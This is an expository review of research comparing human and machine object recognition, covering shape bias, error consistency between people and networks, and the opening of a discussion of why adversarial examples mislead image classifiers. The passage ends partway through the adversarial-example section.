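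Architecture alone probably does not explain the advantage of transformers. Hermann and colleagues tested networks that replaced convolution with self-attention, which transformers use to relate image patches to one another, and found about the same texture bias as in ordinary CNNs. Transformers are often trained on much more data than CNNs and on different tasks, so comparisons between published networks rarely isolate one cause.

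Gavrikov and colleagues studied vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model and answer questions about pictures. They showed the models the cue-conflict pictures and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. The models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above that of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 but well below the human 96%. Most of the models also had a higher shape bias than the large CLIP network on its own, even though many of them used CLIP as their image network.

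The wording of the question strongly affected the models' answers. The researchers asked some models to identify the shape or the texture, and had another language model search for wordings that would shift the answers further. Depending on the wording, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%, while how often it named one of the two cues barely changed. Its image network must therefore have passed on information about both. Yet the models tested usually put nearly all their confidence in one answer, and the other cue was rarely even their second choice.

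A shape bias that changes by 23 points with the wording cannot be a fixed property of how a system sees. To some extent, this is also true of people, whose shape bias in the original experiment fell from 96% to about 70% when they were told to ignore shape.

Newer models also differ from one another in their preferences. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested recent open models on seven other conflicts, with ten human answers for each picture. The conflict most like the one between shape and texture combined the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. In the table, "when asked" means the question directed the model to the coarse pattern.

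| | Coarse picture named, neutral question | Coarse picture named when asked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% |

Even when asked directly for the coarse picture, none of these models named it as often as people did without being asked. Viewing conditions may explain some of the gap, because people favour the coarse picture more when the image looks small or far away. Prompting easily shifted other preferences. Gemma-4-12B named a word written across a photograph in 6.6% of cases, but in 98.7% when asked for the text. Several of the cues for which prompting had little effect were hard to recover from the image network's output, so the language model had little information about them.

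Vision-language models also resemble people in some judgments about shape. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), people and five models were shown an object with an invented name beside an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the name could apply to both. The objects ranged from ordinary chairs to things that do not exist. Both people and models gave lower ratings when the shape had changed than when the texture had. But the models accepted the name for many altered objects that people rejected, so their judgments matched people's more closely on which kinds of change matter than on how much change is too much.

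### Training on an infant's view

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with weak colours, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this development by filtering the training photographs. They based the filters on decades of measurements of visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision in people from birth to the age of 25. In the main version, each pass through the photographs stood for two months of life. All the tests used unfiltered pictures.

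An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Filtering tuned for accuracy raised these to 70% and 65.0%. Filtering tuned for shape raised the shape bias to 90%, within the human range. A compromise between the two gave a shape bias of 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

The contrast filter accounted for most of the effect. It removes the faintest components of a picture, and more of them at younger ages. Strong contrasts tend to mark an object's main structure, while faint ones carry much of its surface detail. Among networks trained with different combinations of filters, the contrast filter alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three filters together. Shuffling the filter settings in time gave a lower shape bias than applying them in order of the simulated child's age.

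This training still differs greatly from a child's experience, since the network learned from labelled photographs, one still picture at a time. Lu and colleagues also do not claim that the filters reproduce exactly what infants see. But the experiment does show that a network can develop a high shape bias without stylized pictures or an enormous training set.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognise a shape formed by the arrangement of things in a scene, which people do easily. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of pictures, a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures in 14.3%, and the network with the strongest infant-like filtering in 36.2%. That last network named the scene in only 20% of pictures, compared with about 60% for the others. Its advantage in recognising shape therefore extends beyond the cue-conflict pictures, although it still missed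 most of the hidden shapes.

### Shape bias without whole shapes

A network can score well for shape by using small pieces of outline, such as a pointed ear or the curve of a tusk. To test whether it uses the whole shape, researchers have to rearrange the parts without altering them.

Nicholas Baker and James Elder did this in 2022 with black silhouettes. Doshi and colleagues write that the pair cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. Baker and Elder called the results "Frankensteins". Most of the outline stays the same, but the parts of the animal no longer fit together. According to York University, where Elder works, these figures confused people but not the networks. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) adds that changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not help, and that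 no network accurately predicted people's answers trial by trial.

A network that is unaffected by a Frankenstein has in a sense failed, because this suggests that its answer depends little on how the halves are arranged. The test has weaknesses, though. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and Doshi and colleagues point out that silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

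Their own anagram test, in which the same 16 pieces form two different animals, avoids both problems. They gave it to 86 networks, including some from three families designed or known to have a higher shape bias. One family was trained on stylized pictures and another on pictures altered to mislead the network. In the third, only the most active units in each layer passed on their signals. All three methods raised the shape bias substantially, but the anagram scores rose slightly or not at all. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

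Familiarity with the style of the anagrams is unlikely to be the main reason that networks trained on web images do better on them. The anagrams look like paintings, which are rare in ImageNet and common on the web. But networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains over a million pictures with painted surfaces, gained almost nothing on the anagrams.

The highest scores came from transformers trained to match pictures with text, such as SigLIP, and from DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on pictures without labels or text. One DINOv2 network named both animals in 61% of pairs, so training on text is not necessary for a high score. Elder had suggested that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories to become as sensitive to arrangement as people. These results are consistent with his suggestion, but the successful networks were also trained on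 far more pictures.

Doshi and colleagues then restricted which patches could exchange information while the DINOv2 network ran. When they let each patch take in information only from patches one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. When they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones, the score hardly changed. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels, which had a much lower score to begin with, depended less on distant patches. A later study, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that high-scoring networks also preserve the positions of the patches into their deeper layers, while the information about each patch's content changes to reflect its surroundings.

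So some networks do recognise an object by relating its distant parts. People must also combine distant parts to pass the test, but the experiments don't show whether the brain does it the same way.

### Broken outlines

People can also recognise an object when most of its outline is missing, by joining the remaining fragments into a continuous contour. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this with 50 people and 1,038 networks. They replaced the outlines of everyday objects with dots or short line segments that followed the contour, and removed more and more of these fragments. With only 35% of the fragments left, people still got half the pictures right, while most networks did barely better than the 8.3% expected from guessing among the 12 categories.

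Training a new output layer on 120 fragmented pictures helped the networks, but on average they gained much less than people did as more fragments appeared. The size of the original training set explained most of the differences between networks (a correlation of 0.81), and architecture explained little. Networks trained on billions of pictures began to approach human performance.

People did better with line segments than with dots, presumably because a segment's direction indicates where the contour goes next. Most networks had the same advantage, but it was smaller. In a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures, the advantage was barely half as large as in people, despite the network's high shape bias.

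Training on fragments raised the shape bias more than training on stylized pictures did. Lonnqvist and colleagues take this as evidence that joining contours leads to a preference for shape. But adding only the dot pictures to ordinary ImageNet training was enough to produce a stronger shape bias than the stylized network had, so practice with pictures that have no texture could explain the result equally well. The networks trained on fragments also became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour pictures.

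GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, recognised the fragmented objects almost as well as people did, with no special training. In the test by Lu and colleagues, it named only 15% of the shapes hidden in scenes, even though it was asked to look for them.

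## Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

A person and an image classifier get the same pictures wrong more often than they would by chance, but less often than two people do. The size of this gap depends on the network, the pictures and details of the calculation that are easy to overlook. For one network, slightly blurring the pictures closed more than half of the gap.

The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues adapted in 2020 from a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's answers to the same questions. They also drew on David Green, who argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus, not only the average score. Green expected that once such theories became good enough, accuracy would no longer be a good way to judge them.

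### Counting shared errors

Suppose two observers, each a person or a network, classify the same pictures, and we record only whether each answer was right. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the pictures and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement is the sum:

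c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

If two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their κ then depends on how many pictures they both get wrong.

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
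| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 84 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

Both observers score 90% in every row. A negative κ means they tend to fail on different pictures, and at this accuracy κ cannot go below −0.11.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning with a model in which one observer copies some of the other's results and gets the rest right or wrong independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of results copied, so a κ of 0.33 corresponds to copying a third of them.

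The formula does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If one observer calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a bottle, that counts as a shared error.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Two systems that use the same strategy make the same errors, except for lapses. Since people do lapse, the right benchmark for a network's κ with a person is the κ between two people, which is well below 1.

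Shared errors do not prove that two systems work the same way, because the pictures themselves may cause the errors. For example, ten of 100 photographs might be too dark to show an animal's outline or surface. If the rule that uses only the outline and the rule that uses only the surface both guess wrong on exactly those ten, κ is 1 even though the rules use different information.

Two systems that work the same way can be expected to make the same mistakes only if they receive the same information. A short-sighted person makes different mistakes reading an eye chart with and without glasses, but uses the same brain both times.

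### The first comparison

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet, using ordinary photographs and the silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images from the earlier work on texture. For the cue-conflict images, they counted an answer as correct only if it named the shape category. The table shows κ on those images.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
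| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections, which ordinary CNNs lack, and its designers modelled it on the primate visual system. At the time, it led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their activity predicts the firing of neurons. Yet it made almost the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were no more like people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

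The CNNs agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of altered picture. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. Agreement between CNNs and people was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and the edge drawings. It was higher on silhouettes, where networks with better ImageNet scores also made more humanlike errors. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

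That may well be true, but the near-zero figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because κ cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart. Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 20. They agree most if the network's 20 successes are all among the person's 90. Both are then right on 20 pictures and both wrong on 10, so c_obs is 0.30. Since c_exp is 0.26, κ is only 0.05.

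The real accuracies were nearly as far apart. ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 18% of the cue-conflict images, and people gave it for 78% on average. With those accuracies, κ could not have been much above 0.12, so the observed 0.068 was more than half of the maximum. On edge drawings, where ResNet-50 scored 14% and people 87%, the maximum was about 0.05. The difference in accuracy is itself a sign that the network works differently, but a low κ adds little further evidence. On silhouettes, ResNet-50 scored 54% and people 75%, so κ could vary much more.

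The same problem affects a comparison of networks trained on stylized pictures. As shape bias rose from 21% to 81%, κ with people on the cue-conflict images rose from 0.068 to 0.195. But a network that gives more shape answers also scores closer to people on this test, which raises the maximum possible κ. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that the network's remaining errors became more humanlike.

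The accuracy gap does not explain why CNNs agreed so closely with one another. Their common training set might.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) turned the comparison into a standard test, known as model-vs-human, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 responses from 90 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, as in the cue-conflict experiment. Five of the 17 sets of altered pictures used a single kind of alteration, such as sketches or silhouettes. The other twelve used distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, most of them at several strengths. Several people saw exactly the same pictures, which is necessary for measuring error consistency.

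The researchers tested 52 networks. The best, trained on between 14 million and 940 million pictures, matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but their errors still differed from people's. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million pictures, was far more accurate than people overall but had a low κ with them. CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions, had the highest κ with people.

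On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were still more accurate than most networks, and more accurate networks made more humanlike errors. On the other twelve, where the leading networks had overtaken people, more accurate networks did not have a higher κ.

The limit on κ probably accounts for part of this pattern. The limit rises as a network's accuracy approaches that of people from below, and falls as the network overtakes them. Klein and colleagues prove that a network that makes no errors has a κ of 0 with everyone. κ can therefore fall simply because a network has become better than people at the task.

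The most encouraging result came from sketches, on which CLIP and some networks trained on 940 million pictures made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. Most of the other networks, including vision transformers and those trained without labels, made errors much like one another's.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, two networks of the same design trained on very different pictures should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. In line with this prediction, the researchers report that switching the training set between ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet changes a network's errors more than replacing ResNet-50 with VGG-16 does. Networks may therefore agree with one another simply because they learned from the same material, so their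 agreement is poor evidence that the task has only one good solution.

### How certain is a κ?

The early studies usually reported κ without a margin of error. The benchmark has only 160 to 640 pictures for each distortion strength, so a few pictures can change κ noticeably. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A program draws pictures at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a set of the same size, then recalculates κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range of plausible values.

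In a simulation with a true κ of 0.5 and 400 pictures, that range was about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between people and networks in the 2021 results. Averaging over the 17 sets makes the final scores more precise, but each network's range still overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. People also remained clearly more consistent with one another than any network was with them.

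Klein and colleagues found similar problems in the part of Brain-Score that uses these data. They estimate that any of the top ten networks except the leader could really be the second best. Many published claims that one network is slightly more humanlike than another therefore have little support. Klein and colleagues recommend that future experiments use at least 1,000 pictures per observer and aim for an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough errors to compare.

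### Imagen and the blurred pictures

In 2023, an image generator set a record for humanlike errors. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used three systems that make pictures from written descriptions as classifiers. To classify a picture with Google's Imagen, they added random noise to it, had Imagen restore it from a description for each category, such as "A bad photo of a bear", and picked the category whose restored picture was closest to the original.

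Imagen reached a κ of 0.31 with people, compared with 0.28 for CLIP, and had a shape bias of 99%. The result bore on an old debate about human vision. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain infers what could have caused the signals from the eyes, which requires some internal model of how objects produce images. Most classifiers have no such model and learn only to label pictures. If a generator made more humanlike errors than any of them, that could hint that the brain recognises objects partly by generating them.

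But the other two generators did not support this reading. Stable Diffusion scored 0.26 and Parti 0.23, both below CLIP. Jaini and colleagues also gave the three generators pictures of different sizes, which they listed among the limitations of the comparison. Imagen's pictures were 64 pixels a side, Parti's were 256 and Stable Diffusion's were 512.

Shrinking a picture removes its fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this loss of detail alone could produce Imagen's score. They used OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP that does not generate pictures, without changing its weights. In one test they shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, and in another they blurred it. The people had responded to the original, sharp pictures.

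| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk and enlarged | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring raised the κ of OpenCLIP, a non-generative network, well above Imagen's. OpenCLIP's κ improved for every type of distortion, and almost all the other networks tested also improved. Too much blur lowered κ again. The researchers then had a program learn which levels of detail to keep to maximize κ. It kept mainly the coarse ones and reached a κ of 0.38, although it learned from the same pictures used for the final score.

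These results show that a model does not need generative training to get a score like Imagen's. Small pictures may have caused Imagen's humanlike errors. That would also fit the lower scores of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received more detailed pictures. But the results do not prove it, since Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen itself with larger pictures.

The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to exactly the human average. Matching the accuracies raises the maximum possible κ, which may account for part of the improvement, but a drop in accuracy alone would not produce it. If OpenCLIP had lost those six points through random errors, its κ would have fallen to about 0.24, treating the benchmark as a single test. The new errors must have been largely on pictures that people also found hard.

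There is a good reason why they should. The optics of the eye blur an image slightly, and the first stages of the nervous system filter it further. Vision scientists measure the combined effect by finding the faintest stripes people can detect at each width. People are relatively poor at detecting fine stripes that they see only briefly. Wolff and colleagues calculated this sensitivity for the benchmark's viewing time of 200 milliseconds and found that the blur with the highest κ was close to the best match for it. Filtering the pictures with the human sensitivity curve gave a κ of 0.365. The curve came from measurements published in 1979, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the benchmark.

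One reading of the result is that the blurred network really is more like a person. The participants' eyes and early nervous systems removed some of the detail in the pictures, and a model of human vision should account for that loss. On this view, earlier comparisons underestimated how similar the rest of the process was, because the networks were using details that people could not see.

The other reading is that we can learn very little from the improvement about how people recognise objects after those early stages. OpenCLIP's weights did not change, so the rise from 0.28 to 0.37 cannot reflect a change in how it gets from a picture to a label. Someone who saw only the two scores might have credited the higher one to a better architecture or a more humanlike way of learning, much as some credited Imagen's score to generative training.

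The two readings are compatible because they concern different stages of vision. Together they suggest that researchers should match what people and networks can see before drawing conclusions from their errors. Showing people the pictures for longer would be a useful test. They would see more fine detail, so the blur that best matches their errors should be weaker. Wolff and colleagues did not try this, partly because people given more time make too few errors for κ to be reliable, and partly because they start to move their eyes around the picture.

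A system can exceed the human figure of 0.43, because one that matches the majority on each picture can agree with each person better than people agree with one another. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible average κ with the benchmark's participants is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Any system much more accurate than that must agree with people less than this maximum.

### Sorting pictures by difficulty

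A single κ for the whole benchmark also mixes easy pictures with very hard ones. The strength of a distortion is no guide to its difficulty, because there is no common unit for comparing an amount of noise with an amount of blur. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used people's accuracy as the unit instead. For each distortion at each strength, they calculated

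difficulty score = (L_altered − L_unaltered) ÷ s

where L is people's average accuracy after a transformation, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), that spreads out values close to 100%, and s is how much people varied on unaltered pictures. The further the score falls below zero, the harder the pictures.

The scores fell into four groups: almost normal, mildly difficult, severely difficult and unrecognisable. People were only guessing at the unrecognisable pictures and agreed very little with one another, so those pictures cannot be used to test whether a network resembles people. In general, people's pattern of errors depended more on how hard the pictures were than on the type of distortion.

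Xu and colleagues compared 31 networks on the mild and severe groups, dividing each network's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same pictures. Networks trained on images with text, such as CLIP, scored well in both groups. On the mild distortions, CNNs agreed with people more than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on normal pictures. On the severe distortions the order reversed, and the CNNs' κ was close to zero for blur and noise. A benchmark would therefore rank transformers higher relative to CNNs if more of its distortions were severe.

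Pictures that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for networks. CNNs are often much less accurate than people on severely distorted pictures, which again limits κ, so their near-zero κ on those pictures may partly reflect their lower accuracy. None of the 31 networks agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, but Xu and colleagues did not add the blur that brought OpenCLIP much closer to that level.

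Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on pictures both got wrong, which κ leaves out, and again corrected for chance. On mildly difficult pictures, several networks agreed with people almost as much as two people agreed with each other. The researchers suggest that mild distortions can make an object look like one particular other thing, which misleads people and networks alike. With very low-contrast pictures, people agreed strongly on which ones they could recognise, but when two people were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong answer.

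## Why do changes too small to notice mislead networks?

Networks trained on labelled photographs pick up faint patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice. An attacker can reverse these patterns by changing many pixels very slightly, which makes the network give a wrong answer. This is the best-tested explanation, but it does not cover every case, because some misleading changes exploit a defect in a particular network. Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause.

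### Attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a network gives a wrong answer. To a computer, an image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the three colour values of each pixel. If c is the correct label, the attacker looks for a list of changes δ that meets two conditions:

- the network's top answer for x + δ is not c
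- no single value changes by more than a small limit ε

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels on each side, in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. The usual limit on changes to these images is 8/255. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most 8 steps. For ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255.

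A program can find such changes in much the same way as a training program finds weights. With the weights fixed, it calculates how each colour value in the picture affects the network's error, shifts every value a little in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so testers run several strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly after all of them. A better attack could only lower the score. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), one ordinary CNN classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

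Changes designed to mislead one network often mislead others too, even networks with a different architecture. A good explanation also has to account for this.

### Thousands of small effects

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that networks respond to small changes in a nearly linear way, so that thousands of tiny effects add up. The simplest case is a score that multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds the results. A picture 224 pixels a side has 150,528 colour values (224 × 224 × 3). Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who raises each value that has a positive weight by 4/255, and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount, moves the score by

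150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

If the attacker picks the direction of each shift at random instead, most of the effects cancel out. The typical movement is then

√150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06

The worst change therefore has about 388 times the effect of a typical random change of the same size, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of values. That would explain how a network can withstand visible random noise and still fail on a carefully chosen change that nobody can see.

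But networks are not really linear, even over such short distances. If they were, a single step in the right direction would be the best possible attack, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better in practice when they take many small steps and recalculate the direction each time. The calculation also takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training would give so much weight to patterns that people never notice.

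### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a reason: the patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any rule f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and features scaled to have an average of 0, a feature is

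- useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- robust if the average of y × f(x + δ) is still above zero when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each image
- non-robust if it is useful but the attacker can push that average below zero

For example, a measure of furriness might average 0.8, and an attacker can reduce it by only 0.1. A faint pattern of pixels might average 0.3, and the attacker can reduce it by 0.5, to −0.2, so that it indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because it only compares the network's answers with the labels.

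To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

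| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence is in the last row, where every dog in the training set has the label "cat". A network that relied on what people can see would learn to call dogs cats and get almost every real photograph wrong. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, but the new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. The first network produced these alterations, but they could only have helped with unaltered photographs if those photographs contained similar patterns.

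On this account, a network misled by an adversarial example is working properly, using evidence that is normally reliable but that the attacker has faked without visibly changing the object. Much of the network's success on ordinary photographs could then depend on information that people don't use to recognize objects. The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network can also mislead others, since networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to mislead a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled most often.

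Another of their experiments has held up less well. They adjusted an unrelated photograph until its activity in the second-to-last layer of a network matched that of a target photograph. The network had undergone adversarial training, which uses altered images to teach a network to keep its answers steady despite the alterations. The adjusted photograph should preserve the patterns in the target that such a network uses, and few others. A network given ordinary training on these adjusted images had some resistance to attack, which suggested that removing non-robust features from the data could be enough to provide it.

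Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% against changes of up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found signs that their network had gone back to using non-robust features, so cleaning the data does not reliably remove them.

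### Are the patterns real features?

The mislabelled-image experiment shows that faint patterns can predict a label, even if they contain little information about the object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether the patterns are useful for other kinds of learning. They used the matching method to make two sets of images, one with an ordinary network and the other with an adversarially trained one. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways. One way used the labels, and the other three used unlabelled images to train networks to recognise two versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. Finally, they trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned.

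Li and colleagues compared each accuracy with the accuracy after the same kind of training on natural photographs. For CIFAR-10 images made with the adversarially trained network, even the worst of the four kinds of training kept 79% of the normal accuracy. For images made with the ordinary network, the worst kept only 31%, although training with labels still worked well. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

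This limits what we can conclude from the original experiment but doesn't overturn it. The patterns did work for classifying untouched photographs, and Li and colleagues did not test the mislabelled images themselves. But the patterns seem to be useful mainly for naming classes, whereas a cat's outline also helps predict what a hidden part of the picture contains.

Some of the patterns may also be more familiar than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of them are small pieces of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To check this, they trained a network on mislabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that it could learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on images made by the corresponding method to preserve only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated,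 the network could do no better than guess.

On CIFAR-10 it scored between 21% and 23%, about twice the chance level. Some visible information could have leaked into the random labels, so Springer and colleagues also used the stricter version, in which every class has a fixed wrong label. Accuracy then fell to between 11% and 14%. On the nine-class ImageNet pictures, where chance is about 11%, accuracy in the strict version was still 22% to 24%. So at least some non-robust features accompany visible ones, though with scores this low, many others may not.

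### Defects of a single network

An attack may also succeed without using any pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues looked for such cases by training four more copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies should also respond to an altered image of a dog if it contains a real "cat" pattern, but should hardly respond if the change exploits a defect in the first network.

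Their measure is the change in the copies' combined answer, divided by the typical difference between the copies' answers to ordinary images of the two classes. A value of 1 means that altering the dog image changes the copies' answer as much as replacing it with a real cat would. A value near 0 suggests a defect. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that had a value below 0.10.

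| Largest change allowed | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% |

In an ordinary network, the smallest attacks mostly exploit defects, while attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 almost never do. Adversarial training makes both kinds of attack harder. Far fewer attacks succeed at 8/255, but defects account for over a third of those that do.

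The defects are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples that misled one network but not its copies, then slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured them. The network then gave the right answer in 86% of cases, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with both ordinary adversarial examples and these one-network examples. With the ordinary examples, the new networks scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. With the one-network examples, they scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. A network can learn about real photographs from small alterations only if the alterations contain patterns that other networks can use.

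The classification depends on the assumption that copies of a network learn the same patterns. If only one of the five copies learned a genuine pattern, the measure would count that pattern as a defect.

### Too many concepts in too little space

Other researchers look for the cause in how networks store information. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three concepts can fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Raising one by 1 then lowers the reading for each of the others by 0.5. With thousands of overlapping concepts, an attacker could combine many of these small side effects.

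In experiments with artificial data, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in very small networks changed their robustness, and that making the networks more robust changed their superposition. They report only the second effect in ResNet-18, a full-sized image classifier. That fits their account, but it does not show that superposition makes full-sized networks vulnerable. The account is also compatible with non-robust features, since a network could store genuine but faint patterns in overlapping directions.

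### How many dimensions does "cat" have?

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They consider the set of all possible images that a network classifies as, for example, a cat with a probability above 90%. If this set extends through nearly all of image space, any picture of a dog or a truck will be close to some image that the network classifies as a cat.

To explore the set, they start with random coloured noise and adjust it until the network is 90% sure that it is a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how the resulting images vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along each independent direction, the participation ratio is

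dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

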